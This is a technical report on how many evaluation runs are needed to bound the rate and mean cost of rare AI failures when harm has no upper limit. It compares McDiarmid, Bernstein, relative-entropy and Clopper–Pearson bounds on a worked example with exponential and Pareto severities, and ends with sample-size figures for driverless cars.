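# How many samples can bound the rate and cost of rare AI failures when harm has no upper limit

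## Failure rates, harm scores and tails: what has to be estimated

In a statistical safety evaluation, evaluators run an AI system many times, score the harm in each run, and infer from the scores how the system will behave in use. This is hardest when failures are rare and severe, because a feasible number of runs may include none. The number of runs needed depends on the claim. Independent runs are enough to bound how often harm exceeds a fixed level. An upper bound on average harm also requires an assumption about how large the rarest harms can get, and when harm has no upper limit, the runs cannot confirm that assumption.

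Suppose an evaluator has run a new model a million times, has found no severe failure, and must decide whether to recommend its release. The observed failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be one in ten million. At that rate, a million runs would contain no severe failure about nine times in ten, while a billion conversations after release would contain about a hundred. Developers face this problem. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a candidate model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information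 once it handles billions of requests.

Observing no events does not show that the risk is zero, as Hanley and Lippman-Hand warned in 1983 in a discussion that *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) calls seminal. Some developers report 0% without a denominator or rounding rule, which does not even establish that the count was zero, according to an audit in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026).

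### Harm scores and failure rates

The evaluator gives each run of the system a harm score X, a number that is at least zero. A run may be a single response or a whole task carried out with tools. Zero means no harm, and there may be no largest value, since dollars lost or hours of outage have no natural ceiling. This makes it difficult to use McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality, a standard tool for such problems, because it requires that changing one run move the computed result by at most a fixed amount.

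Harm scores have to be quantities that can be meaningfully added. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework for connecting AI test results to deployment decisions, applies expected loss only to harms on a ratio scale, where a score of 20 is twice as bad as a score of 10. Much of the data on AI harm is not on such a scale. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyzes severity ratings of real incidents along ten dimensions, including physical, financial and privacy harm, and treats the ratings only as an ordering. Averaging such ratings does not give an amount of harm, but it still makes sense to count how many incidents reach a given level, as Srivastava recommends for ordinal harms.

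A run is a failure if its harm qualifies under a rule that the evaluator fixes in advance, and the failure rate r is the probability that a single run fails. Srivastava uses "failure" to mean a technical error, which a safeguard may still stop before it reaches anyone. Here, an error stopped in time has a harm score of zero, so r combines the chance that the system errs with the chance that the error gets past the safeguards.

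The exceedance rate is the probability that one run's harm score is above a stated threshold s, or P(X > s). It is a failure rate with an explicit severity cutoff. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate this kind of probability using response length in tokens as the severity, since runaway responses waste computing resources. For catastrophic harm, the thresholds come from law and security policy. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) had no definition of "severe harm" from the developer, so they looked for one. New York's RAISE Act sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 people killed or severely injured, or over a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The reviewers chose more than 100 deaths, thousands of casualties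 or over a billion in economic impact.

A model's observed failure rate depends on the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol as well as on the model itself, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. For example, a stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the rate even if the model hasn't changed. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) accordingly reports results under three nested definitions of failure: the first counts only harmful answers, the second adds any other answer that is not a refusal, and the third adds gibberish.

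What is randomized matters as much as how outputs are scored. Eshra and colleagues make the model's output deterministic and draw the prompts at random, and they caution that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the input and takes the probability over the model's possible outputs. OpenAI's replay method draws real conversations. The full paper on it, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes the forecasts as conditional on the sampled traffic, which left out enterprise customers and conversations with file attachments. All three quantities are legitimate failure rates, but a bound on one does not bound the others.

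### Equal failure rates, unequal harm

Mean harm is the expected harm score per run, E[X]. When every run without a failure scores zero,

E[X] = r × (mean severity of a failure).

Suppose two customer-service agents issue refunds, and each fails once in 100,000 runs. Every failure of agent A costs $1. Agent B's failures also cost $1, except for one in a thousand, which costs $1 million. A's mean harm is $0.00001 per run. B's failures cost about $1,001 on average, so its mean harm is about $0.01 per run, roughly a thousand times A's. Over a billion runs, the expected cost is $10,000 for A and about $10 million for B.

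A million runs of either agent will contain about ten failures. If B fails ten times, there is a 99% chance that all ten failures cost a dollar each, and in that case the evaluator's records for the two agents look alike.

Frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling while the largest losses per incident appear to be rising. The failure rate alone would reflect the fall in incidents but not the rise in the largest losses. The blueprint adds that rare, severe events could come to account for most of the expected loss if little is done to control the largest losses.

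### What 95% confidence means

No finite number of runs reveals r or E[X] exactly. What an evaluator can compute is an upper confidence bound: a number U, obtained from the runs by a procedure fixed beforehand, such that

P(U ≥ r) ≥ 1 − δ, whatever the true value of r.

The definition for mean harm is the same, with E[X] in place of r. The failure rate is fixed, but U is random because another million runs could give a different value. The confidence is 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05 unless stated otherwise, so the bound is too low in at most one in twenty repetitions of the whole evaluation.

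A certificate is an upper confidence bound that holds at its confidence level for every distribution in a stated class. The class might contain all distributions of harm scores, or only those with a variance below 4. A narrower class usually permits a smaller upper bound, but the bound is no longer guaranteed to hold at that level if the system's harms follow a distribution outside the class.

The 95% describes how often the procedure gives a correct bound, not the probability that a particular bound is correct. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call confusing the two the fundamental confidence fallacy, and illustrate it with a deliberately useless procedure. A version for failure rates ignores the runs and randomly reports an upper bound of 1 with probability 0.95 or 0 with probability 0.05. If the true failure rate is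 above zero, this procedure has exactly 95% confidence, yet a reported bound of 0 is certainly wrong. Good procedures use the data and avoid this problem, but a procedure can meet the definition of confidence without doing so.

An evaluator with a 95% bound on r cannot conclude that r lies below it with 95% probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, explains that this conclusion requires a prior distribution, a statement of how plausible each value of r was before the test. The guide also stresses that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct. Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, regarded them as a rule for behavior, in which one acts as if the bound held, knowing that this policy is seldom wrong in the long run. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results,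 and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, from students to statisticians, and found that people still often misread confidence intervals as probability ranges.

### Moments and tails

Whether mean harm can be certified depends on the upper tail of X, meaning how fast the exceedance rate falls as the threshold rises. Moments and the moment generating function are two ways to describe this tail.

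The moment of order p is E[X^p]. The first moment is the mean, and the variance is E[X²] − (E[X])². A larger p puts more weight on large scores, and a moment can be infinite even when every score is finite. A moment bound M_p is an assumed upper limit on E[X^p] for some p above 1.

The moment generating function is E[exp(λX)], taken as a function of λ. Expanding the exponential shows where the name comes from:

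E[exp(λX)] = 1 + λE[X] + λ²E[X²]/2 + λ³E[X³]/6 + …

The function is finite at some λ above zero only if every moment of X is finite and the moments do not grow too fast with their order. Many classical sample bounds depend on this function being finite.

An exponential distribution with mean μ passes the test. Its moment of order p is p!·μ^p for whole p, which is always finite, and its moment generating function equals 1/(1 − λμ) for λ below 1/μ and diverges at λ = 1/μ (Zhang and Chen, 2020, *Concentration Inequalities for Statistical Inference*).

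If severity S follows a power law, its moment generating function, E[exp(λS)], is infinite for every λ above zero, because exp(λs) eventually outgrows any power of s. For example, the Pareto distribution from 1 upward, with tail index a, has P(S > s) = s^(−a) for every s of at least 1. Its moment of order p is a/(a − p) when p is below a, and infinite otherwise. With a = 1.5 and λ = 0.1, the integrand of the generating function, exp(λs) times the density, is about 0.33 at a severity of 100 and about 1,290 at 200, and it keeps increasing.

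*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) uses the usual definition, in which a distribution is heavy-tailed if its moment generating function is infinite for every λ above zero, and light-tailed otherwise. For harm scores, a light tail falls at least exponentially fast and a heavy tail falls more slowly. A heavy-tailed distribution can still have finite moments of every order, as the lognormal does. The terminology is easy to confuse, because Zhang and Chen use "sub-exponential" for light tails, while the 2015 note uses "subexponential" for a class of heavy ones.

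When two heavy-tailed losses add up to a very large total, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it, whereas two light-tailed losses may contribute about equally.

### The running example

This report compares methods on one artificial system. A run fails if its harm score is above zero, which happens with probability r = 0.00001. The score of a failed run, its severity, follows one of three distributions: exponential with mean 1, Pareto from 1 upward with tail index 2.5, or Pareto from 1 upward with tail index 1.5. *Dark Speculation* (2025) similarly models AI losses as events that arrive at random, with sizes drawn from a separate distribution, and takes the exponential as a simplest case.

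| Severity of a failure | Mean severity | Variance of severity | Mean harm per run | Chance that a failure exceeds 10 | Chance that a failure exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.00001 | 0.000045 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Pareto, index 2.5 | 5/3 | 20/9 | 0.0000167 | 0.0032 | 0.00001 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 3 | infinite | 0.00003 | 0.032 | 0.001 |

Every row has the same failure rate, and the mean harms differ by at most a factor of three, but the tails differ greatly. The means don't explain this, because even an exponential severity with mean 3 would exceed 100 only about three times in 10¹⁵ failures. Over a billion runs, the system fails about 10,000 times. On average, one of those failures should exceed a severity of about 9 in the exponential case, 40 with index 2.5 and 464 with index 1.5.

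The evaluator's million runs will contain about ten failures. Suppose a failure is "severe" if its score is above 100. With tail index 1.5, severe failures occur at a rate of one in a hundred million runs, so there is a 99% chance that none of the ten is severe. Yet severe failures account for a tenth of the mean harm. With index 2.5 they account for a thousandth, and in the exponential case for almost none. Ten observed scores, most of them small, provide little evidence about which of these cases holds.

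All three versions assume that the runs are independent and that r and the severity distribution stay the same throughout. Repeated prompts and shifting traffic can break these assumptions, which are tested later against actual red-team and deployment samples.

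## Checking whether the bounded-differences inequality applies

After n runs, the evaluator computes a statistic from the harm scores, such as their average, and needs to know how far it is likely to be from its expected value. Colin McDiarmid published a general way to bound this distance, the bounded-differences inequality, in 1989. Devroye (1991) presented it as extending Hoeffding's inequality from sums of bounded variables to complicated functions that change little when any one variable changes. Whether it helps in a safety evaluation depends on how much the worst possible run could change the statistic.

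### The inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the independent scores of n runs, and let f be the statistic computed from them. Suppose there are constants c₁, …, cₙ such that replacing the kth score by any other possible score, while the rest stay the same, changes f by at most c_k. Then for every t > 0,

P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σc_k²).

Zhao also states the same bound for the lower tail, P(f − E[f] ≤ −t), in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*. The lower tail matters more for a certificate, because an evaluator whose average is unusually low will underestimate the harm.

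The scores may follow any distribution, and f need not be an average. For example, if each run shows at most one kind of failure, changing one run changes the number of distinct kinds that a red team finds by at most one, so every c_k is 1. But the constants must cover every score the system could produce, including those that never occur in the evaluation.

### The proof, and where it needs a fixed range

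The proof, which takes two pages in *McDiarmid's Inequality* (Hsu, 2024), conditions on the scores one at a time. Let g_k be the expected value of f given the first k scores. Then g₀ = E[f] and gₙ = f, so the increments D_k = g_k − g_{k−1} add up to f − E[f]. Each increment has expectation zero given the earlier scores, because g_{k−1} already averages over the possible scores of run k. This property makes the sequence g₀, g₁, …, gₙ a martingale. For the plain average, D_k is (X_k − E[X])/n.

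The proof uses the fixed range to bound D_k. Given the first k − 1 scores, D_k varies only because X_k can vary. Because the runs are independent, the later scores have the same distribution whatever value X_k takes. For any two values of X_k, the resulting values of g_k therefore differ by the average change in f when only the kth score changes. No such change exceeds c_k, so D_k lies in an interval of length at most c_k, though the interval's position may depend on the earlier scores. Without a finite c_k, this argument doesn't bound the interval's length. The argument also fails if runs share a memory, because changing run k could then change every later run.

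The length of the interval containing an increment is easily confused with the increment's size. Younes (2025), in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, states the intermediate result for increments whose absolute value is at most c_k. That version is false, because such increments can span an interval of length 2c_k. For example, with c_k = 1, a single increment that is +1 or −1 with equal chances exceeds 0.9 half the time, but the formula would allow a probability of at most 0.2. McDiarmid's inequality still holds, since its increments lie in an interval of length c_k.

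Hoeffding's lemma converts this length into a bound on the moment generating function. If D has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then for every λ

E[exp(λD)] ≤ exp(λ²c²/8).

Carnegie Mellon University's *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) bounds K(λ) = log E[exp(λD)]. At λ = 0, both K and its slope are zero, the slope because D has mean zero. The second derivative of K at θ is the variance of D after reweighting its distribution in proportion to exp(θD). Reweighting keeps D within its interval of length c, so this variance is at most c²/4, the variance of a variable that takes each endpoint half the time. Taylor's theorem then gives K(λ) ≤ (λ²/2) × (c²/4) = λ²c²/8.

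It remains to combine the increments. The exponential of their sum is the product of the factors exp(λD_k). With the first n − 1 scores held fixed, the last factor has expectation at most exp(λ²cₙ²/8), whatever those scores are. Taking that number outside the expectation and repeating the step for the factors before it gives

E[exp(λ(f − E[f]))] ≤ exp(λ²Σc_k²/8).

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative variable reaches a level y with probability at most its mean divided by y. For the variable exp(λ(f − E[f])) and the level exp(λt), this means

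P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt + λ²Σc_k²/8) for every λ > 0.

The exponent is smallest at λ = 4t/Σc_k², where it equals −2t²/Σc_k². Applying the same argument to −f bounds the lower tail.

### From bounded scores to unbounded ones

If every score lies between 0 and B, one run can move the average by at most B/n. Then c_k = B/n, Σc_k² = B²/n, and

P(average ≤ E[X] − t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/B²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives a certificate for mean harm, valid for every distribution on [0, B]: with confidence 1 − δ,

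E[X] ≤ average + B × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For a million runs and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.00122 × B. It does not shrink when failures are rare, so even with B = 1 it is 122 times the failure rate in the running example.

The next table shows the effect of increasing B. The middle column gives an upper bound on the chance that the average of a million runs is at least 0.01 too low, and the last column gives the number of runs that would bring the 95% margin down to 0.01.

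| Largest possible score B | Bound on the probability, n = 1,000,000 | Runs for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 15,000 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.5 million |
| 100 | 0.98 | 150 million |
| 1,000 | 0.9998 | 15 billion |

The required number of runs grows with the square of B. For any fixed n and t, the exponent −2nt²/B² tends to zero as B grows, so the bound tends to exp(0) = 1. If scores have no upper limit, the inequality shows only that the probability is at most 1, which is true of every event.

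An evaluator cannot solve this problem by using the largest observed score as B. In the running example with tail index 1.5, the largest score in a million runs has a median of about 6. Setting B = 6 would rule out severities above 6, which account for 41% of the mean harm.

### What one extreme run does to the average

An empty bound may only mean that the condition is stricter than it has to be. That is so for exponential severity, which has no largest value but a light tail. The moment generating function of the harm score is then 1 + rλ/(1 − λ) for λ below 1. Using it in the Markov step, in place of Hoeffding's lemma, gives

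P(average ≥ 2E[X]) ≤ exp(−0.17 × nr).

This is 0.18 for a million runs and about 3 × 10⁻⁷⁵ for a hundred million. The average concentrates exponentially fast even though McDiarmid's inequality gives no bound. Harald Cramér proved a general result of this kind in 1938 for random variables whose moment generating function is finite around zero, according to *Large deviations for sums of multivariate stretched-exponential random variables* (2026).

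For heavy tails, the moment generating function is infinite at every λ above zero, so the Markov step yields an infinite bound. Bakhshizadeh, Maleki and de la Pena (2020), in *Sharp Concentration Results for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, write that the standard technique "clearly fails" there. They recover useful bounds by truncating the scores before applying it. But no proof can give exponential decay when severity follows a power law, because the probability of a large deviation does not decay that fast.

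To see this, note that harm scores are never negative, so the average is at least the largest score divided by n. A single score above ns therefore pushes the average above s, whatever the other runs do:

P(average ≥ s) ≥ P(some run scores above ns) ≈ n × P(X > ns),

where the approximation holds when the last quantity is small. For the Pareto severities of the running example, it equals r × s^(−a) × n^(1−a). With tail index 1.5 it falls as n^(−0.5), and with index 2.5 as n^(−1.5). Both are powers of n.

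With index 1.5, mean harm is 0.00003 per run. Over a million runs, a single run adds that much to the average if its severity is 0.00003 × 1,000,000 = 30. A failure exceeds 30 with probability 30^(−1.5), or about 0.0061, so with ten failures expected, the chance that at least one exceeds 30 is about 6%. With index 2.5, the corresponding severity is 17 and the chance is about 0.9%.

A single run of severity 60 is enough to double the average, while one of severity 30 does so only if the other runs contribute their usual share. At least one run of severity 60 or more occurs in about 2% of evaluations. With a hundred million runs, the required severity rises to 6,000, but there are also a hundred times as many failures, so the chance of at least one such run falls only to 0.2%. In the exponential case, the chance at that size was at most 3 × 10⁻⁷⁵.

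A single extreme run is also the main way such an average becomes very large. Pinelis (2021), in *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand*, proves this for power-law tails with an index between 0 and 2. When the sum exceeds a very high level, almost certainly exactly one summand exceeds that level and the rest add up to little by comparison. The theorem assumes that the distribution is symmetric about zero, which is not true of harm scores, but the lower bound above needs no symmetry. For tail indices above 2, the upper bound that Bakhshizadeh and colleagues derive for m samples contains the term m × exp(−I(mt)), where exp(−I(s)) is their assumed bound on the chance that one sample exceeds s. This term plays the same role as n × P(X > ns) in the lower bound.

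With exponential severity, by contrast, an average of twice the mean harm usually occurs because there are more failures than expected and several are somewhat larger than usual. *Precise large deviations through a uniform Tauberian theorem* (2024) describes this pattern for light tails. Stretched-exponential tails are an intermediate case, heavy but lighter than any power law. One large summand typically causes the deviation, but its probability falls faster than any power of n.

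An extreme run makes the average too high, which is harmless for an upper bound. Underestimates come from evaluations without one. With index 1.5, about 94% of million-run evaluations contain no score above 30, yet severities above 30 supply 18% of the mean harm. The expected average across those evaluations is therefore 0.0000245 instead of 0.00003. This shortfall is modest because the example fixes the tail, but an evaluator who doesn't know the tail doesn't know how much harm is missing. In *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026) extend Aminian's result that large underestimates are exponentially unlikely when a moment bound is available.

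### Checking a statistic

An evaluator can check a statistic by holding all runs but one fixed, replacing that one with the worst run the system could produce, and working out how far the statistic can move. The inequality is informative if this distance has a limit known before the evaluation and the sum of the squared limits across all runs is not much larger than t², where t is the error the evaluator can tolerate.

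| Statistic | Largest change from one run, c_k | What the inequality gives |
|---|---|---|
| Failure count | 1 | A bound on the failure rate, for any severity distribution |
| Average of scores capped at C | C/n | A bound on the capped mean |
| Raw average, scores at most B | B/n | A bound on mean harm |
| Raw average, no largest score | infinite | Nothing |
| Maximum, scores at most B | B | A probability bound that is always close to 1 |
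| Importance-weighted average | Largest possible weight × score, divided by n | A bound only if that product has a known limit |

The bounded-differences inequality applies to a failure count because each run adds at most one, however much harm it does. Replacing a harmless run with one that costs a billion dollars raises the count by only one. The observed failure rate is the count divided by n, so c_k = 1/n and the bound is exp(−2nt²). The same holds for the share of runs above a severity threshold, so the exceedance rate can be bounded even when mean harm cannot. This requires a threshold that doesn't depend on the scores. If the evaluator picks it after seeing them, changing one run can move the threshold and reclassify others.

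A capped average replaces each score X by the smaller of X and C. One run can add at most C/n to the average, so it takes several large runs to raise it far. Chong and Borovkov (2025), in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables*, call this the "multiple large jumps principle" and work out the probabilities for power-law tails with finite variance, motivated by a model of stop-loss insurance. In the running example with index 1.5 and a cap of 10, it takes at least three runs at the cap to add 0.00003 to the average. But the certificate now covers only the expected capped score, which is 0.0000237 per run, or 79% of the mean harm, and the harm beyond the cap needs a separate argument.

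The inequality applies to a raw average only if something outside the data limits the score. Suppose that a payment system rejects any refund above $500, and that the score is the dollar value of wrongly issued refunds, with at most one refund per run. Then B = 500, provided the agent cannot get past the limit. If the score also includes the cost of lost customers or lawsuits, the refund limit no longer bounds it. When the inequality applies, McDiarmid's original version is the one to use, because *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (Birrell, 2026) notes that its constants are better than those of the extensions to unbounded differences. When it doesn't apply, Birrell's extension and the one in *Stability beyond Bounded Differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues) replace the fixed limit with conditions on the moment generating function or on finitely many moments. The evaluator then has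 to assume that those conditions hold.

A finite c_k is not enough to make the inequality useful, as the maximum score over n runs shows. If scores lie between 0 and B, a single run can raise the maximum from 0 to B, no matter how many other runs there are. Every c_k is therefore B, and Σc_k² = nB². Because no deviation can be larger than B, the bound never falls below exp(−2/n), which is 0.999998 for a million runs. Even a tighter bound would only concern the expected maximum of n runs, and a billion conversations after release will usually contain something worse.

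An importance-weighted average multiplies each score by a weight that corrects for drawing runs from a different distribution than the one of interest. These weights can break the condition even when every score is 0 or 1. If red-team sampling produces some kind of failure a thousand times less often than deployment does, one such run has a weight of 1,000 and can move the average by 1,000/n. If the weights on failing runs have no upper limit, c_k has no upper limit either.

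## Counting the samples a failure rate needs

To bound an exceedance rate, the evaluator replaces each harm score X by an indicator Z, which equals 1 if X is above the threshold s and 0 otherwise. Its expectation is the rate in question:

E[Z] = P(X > s).

Z is never more than 1, however severe a failure is. If the runs are independent and each exceeds the threshold with the same probability r, the number K of runs above it has a binomial distribution. When s = 0, r is the failure rate of the running example.

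Unbounded severity therefore doesn't weaken a bound on the failure rate r. But when failures are rare, the bound requires many samples, and how many depends heavily on which inequality the evaluator uses.

### Fifteen billion runs or three hundred thousand

Suppose the evaluator wants to exclude failure rates above 0.00001. McDiarmid's inequality gives, with 95% confidence,

r ≤ K/n + √(ln(20) / (2n)).

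Even if no run fails, the margin has to shrink to 0.00001, which takes 3.00 / (2 × 0.00001²), or about 15 billion runs.

A direct calculation gives about one fifty-thousandth of McDiarmid's number. If r were 0.00001, n runs would all pass with probability (1 − 0.00001)^n, which falls to 5% at about 300,000 runs. At any higher rate, that many runs would be even less likely to all pass. So about 300,000 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that r is below 0.00001.

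Most of the gap comes from overstating the variance of Z, which is r(1 − r), or about 0.00001 here. In McDiarmid's proof, Hoeffding's lemma replaces this variance with 1/4, its largest possible value. This is 25,000 times too large, so using the true variance in the exponent reduces the number of runs from 15 billion to 600,000. The remaining factor of two arises because the corrected formula still puts the chance of a clean record at exp(−nr/2), when it is about exp(−nr).

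The choice of inequality matters far less when failures are common. If no run fails, ruling out a failure rate above 0.1 takes 150 runs with McDiarmid's inequality and 29 with the direct calculation. *COIN* (2025), a method for deciding which of a model's answers to accept, includes proofs for both an exact binomial bound and a Hoeffding-style one.

### The zero-failure rule

For a general rate and confidence level, the evaluator needs (1 − r)^n ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − r)), and for small r the denominator is almost exactly r. Hence

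n ≈ ln(1/δ) / r.

At 95% confidence, the number of clean runs needed is 3.00/r, so n clean runs show that r is at most about 3/n. In medicine, this is called the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 article in the *BMJ*, recommended it to every practising surgeon. The number of runs rises slowly with confidence, to 4.61/r at 99% and 6.91/r at 99.9%, but a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many runs.

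If some runs fail, the evaluator needs a multiplier larger than 3.00. For small r, K is approximately Poisson with mean m = nr. The multiplier for one observed failure is the mean at which one or fewer failures have a 5% chance, so it solves exp(−m)(1 + m) = 0.05. For two failures, the equation is exp(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the solutions in its *Test Length Guide Table* for engineers who must show that a machine meets a required mean time between failures.

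| Failures observed | 95% multiplier | Runs needed to exclude r above 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 630,000 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 1.7 million |
| 20 | 29.06 | 2.9 million |

A longer test is sometimes better than the shortest one because, as NIST points out, tests that allow few failures often reject equipment that is good enough. Suppose the limit on the failure rate is 0.00001 and a model's true rate is half that. A test of 300,000 runs that allows no failures passes the model only 22% of the time, while a test of 1.7 million runs that allows ten passes it 77% of the time. Both tests pass a model whose rate is at the limit 5% of the time.

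The evaluator must also fix the number of runs in advance. An evaluator might plan 300,000 runs, see one failure, extend the test to 474,000 runs and declare success if there are no more failures. At a true rate of 0.00001, this plan passes the model 7.6% of the time, because the chance of passing with no failures in the first 300,000 runs already uses up the whole 5% allowance for error, and the extension adds a second way to pass.

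One objection to using 3/n at all comes from Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), who warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that cautious upper bounds can lead to poor decisions later. If one model has no failures in 10,000 runs and another has none in a million, an evaluator who treats 3/n as each model's failure rate will conclude that the first fails a hundred times as often, when the records show only that it was tested less. Winkler and colleagues would instead put all available information into a prior distribution. They also note that priors meant to express ignorance can disagree. After n clean runs, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a 95% limit of 3.00/n, while Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives about 1.92/n. The objection is sound for decisions that need a best estimate of r. But a certificate only has to limit how often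 the evaluator wrongly declares a rate excluded, and 3/n does that without a prior.

### Exact and approximate bounds for any count

The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, extends the zero-failure argument to any number of failures. If k of n runs fail, the upper bound U(k) is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would have probability exactly δ. At any higher rate, k or fewer failures would be even less likely. U(k) equals the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses this formula to bound the share of attacks that a guardrail misses.

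*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the proof for the lower limit, and the upper limit works the same way. Let k* be the largest count for which P(K ≤ k*) is below δ at the true rate r. U(K) is less than r exactly when K is at most k*, which has probability below δ by the choice of k*. The proof uses no approximation and holds for every n and every r.

The bound is usually a little more cautious than its stated confidence because counts are whole numbers. With a million runs and r = 0.00001, the chance of four or fewer failures is 2.9%, and the chance of five or fewer is 6.7%. The bound is too low only when there are four or fewer failures, so its actual confidence is 97.1%.

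The familiar formula based on the normal distribution errs in the other direction. It adds a multiple of the estimated standard error to the observed rate, and with no failures that standard error is zero. At r = 0.00001 and 100,000 runs, 37% of evaluations contain no failure, and in those the formula gives an upper bound of zero. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for certifying control policies, rejects such intervals as unsafe near zero and uses Clopper–Pearson intervals instead.

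Samples with no failures also give no useful lower bound on the failure rate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied Clopper–Pearson intervals to the probability of harmful output, and the lower limit was zero when none of the samples was harmful. Its intervals also changed abruptly as sampling continued, because a single failure after a long run without any raises the upper bound from 3.00/n to 4.74/n, or by 58%.

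Two other bounds take the small variance of rare failures into account and have explicit formulas. Bernstein's inequality states that

P(K/n ≤ r − t) ≤ exp(−nt² / (2r(1 − r) + 2t/3)).

For most statistics, the variance in such a formula is a separate unknown, but an indicator's variance depends only on r, so the evaluator can solve the inequality for r directly.

The relative-entropy form of the Chernoff bound goes back to the Markov step in McDiarmid's proof, but uses the indicator's own moment generating function, 1 − r + r·exp(λ), in place of Hoeffding's lemma. With the best choice of λ, for any q below r,

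P(K/n ≤ q) ≤ exp(−n × kl(q, r)), where kl(q, r) = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

The quantity kl(q, r) measures how poorly a true rate of r explains an observed rate of q. It is at least 2(q − r)², the exponent in McDiarmid's inequality, so this bound is at least as strong as McDiarmid's. At q = 0, the bound equals (1 − r)^n, the exact probability of no failures in n samples.

| Method | 95% bound, no failures in a million runs | 95% bound, ten failures in a million runs | Clean runs needed to exclude r above 0.00001 |
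|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 0.00122 | 0.00123 | 15 billion |
| Bernstein | 0.0000080 | 0.0000227 | 800,000 |
| Relative entropy | 0.0000030 | 0.0000199 | 300,000 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.0000030 | 0.0000170 | 300,000 |

There is little reason to use anything but Clopper–Pearson for a plain count of failures. The relative-entropy bound is more useful for scores that can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, such as capped and rescaled harm scores, because the binomial formula doesn't apply to them.

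### Excluding a rate and estimating it

Showing that a rate is below some limit takes far fewer runs than measuring the rate. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated both numbers for driverless cars, treating each mile as a trial. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher.

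Estimating a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 failures. The standard error of a count x is about √x, so a 95% interval extends 1.96/√x of the estimate to each side. Setting this equal to 0.2 gives x = (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. At the fatality rate of human drivers, observing that many failures would take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times as many as are needed to rule out a higher rate.

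A third goal is to show that a fleet is safer than human drivers. If its true fatality rate were 20% below the human one, the fleet would need to drive about 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing this, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. Both calculations treat the human rate as known exactly, but Kalra and Paddock note that it is an estimate and has been falling, which raises the requirement further.

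| Miles needed, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude a higher rate, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show a 20% lower rate, with an 80% chance of success | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

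Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million autonomous miles by 2015 without a fatal crash. By the rule of three, that record excluded only rates above 230 deaths per 100 million miles, about 210 times the human rate.

By the same formulas, for an AI system with r = 0.00001, excluding a higher rate takes 300,000 runs without a failure, estimating the rate to within 20% takes 9.6 million runs, and showing that a new model fails 20% less often takes about 12 million. A study the size of OpenAI's replay of 1.3 million conversations could exclude rates above 1 in 430,000 for a behavior that never appeared, if the conversations were independent. But it could estimate a rate to within 20% only for behaviors that occur in at least 1 in 13,500 conversations.

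### What software engineers concluded in 1993

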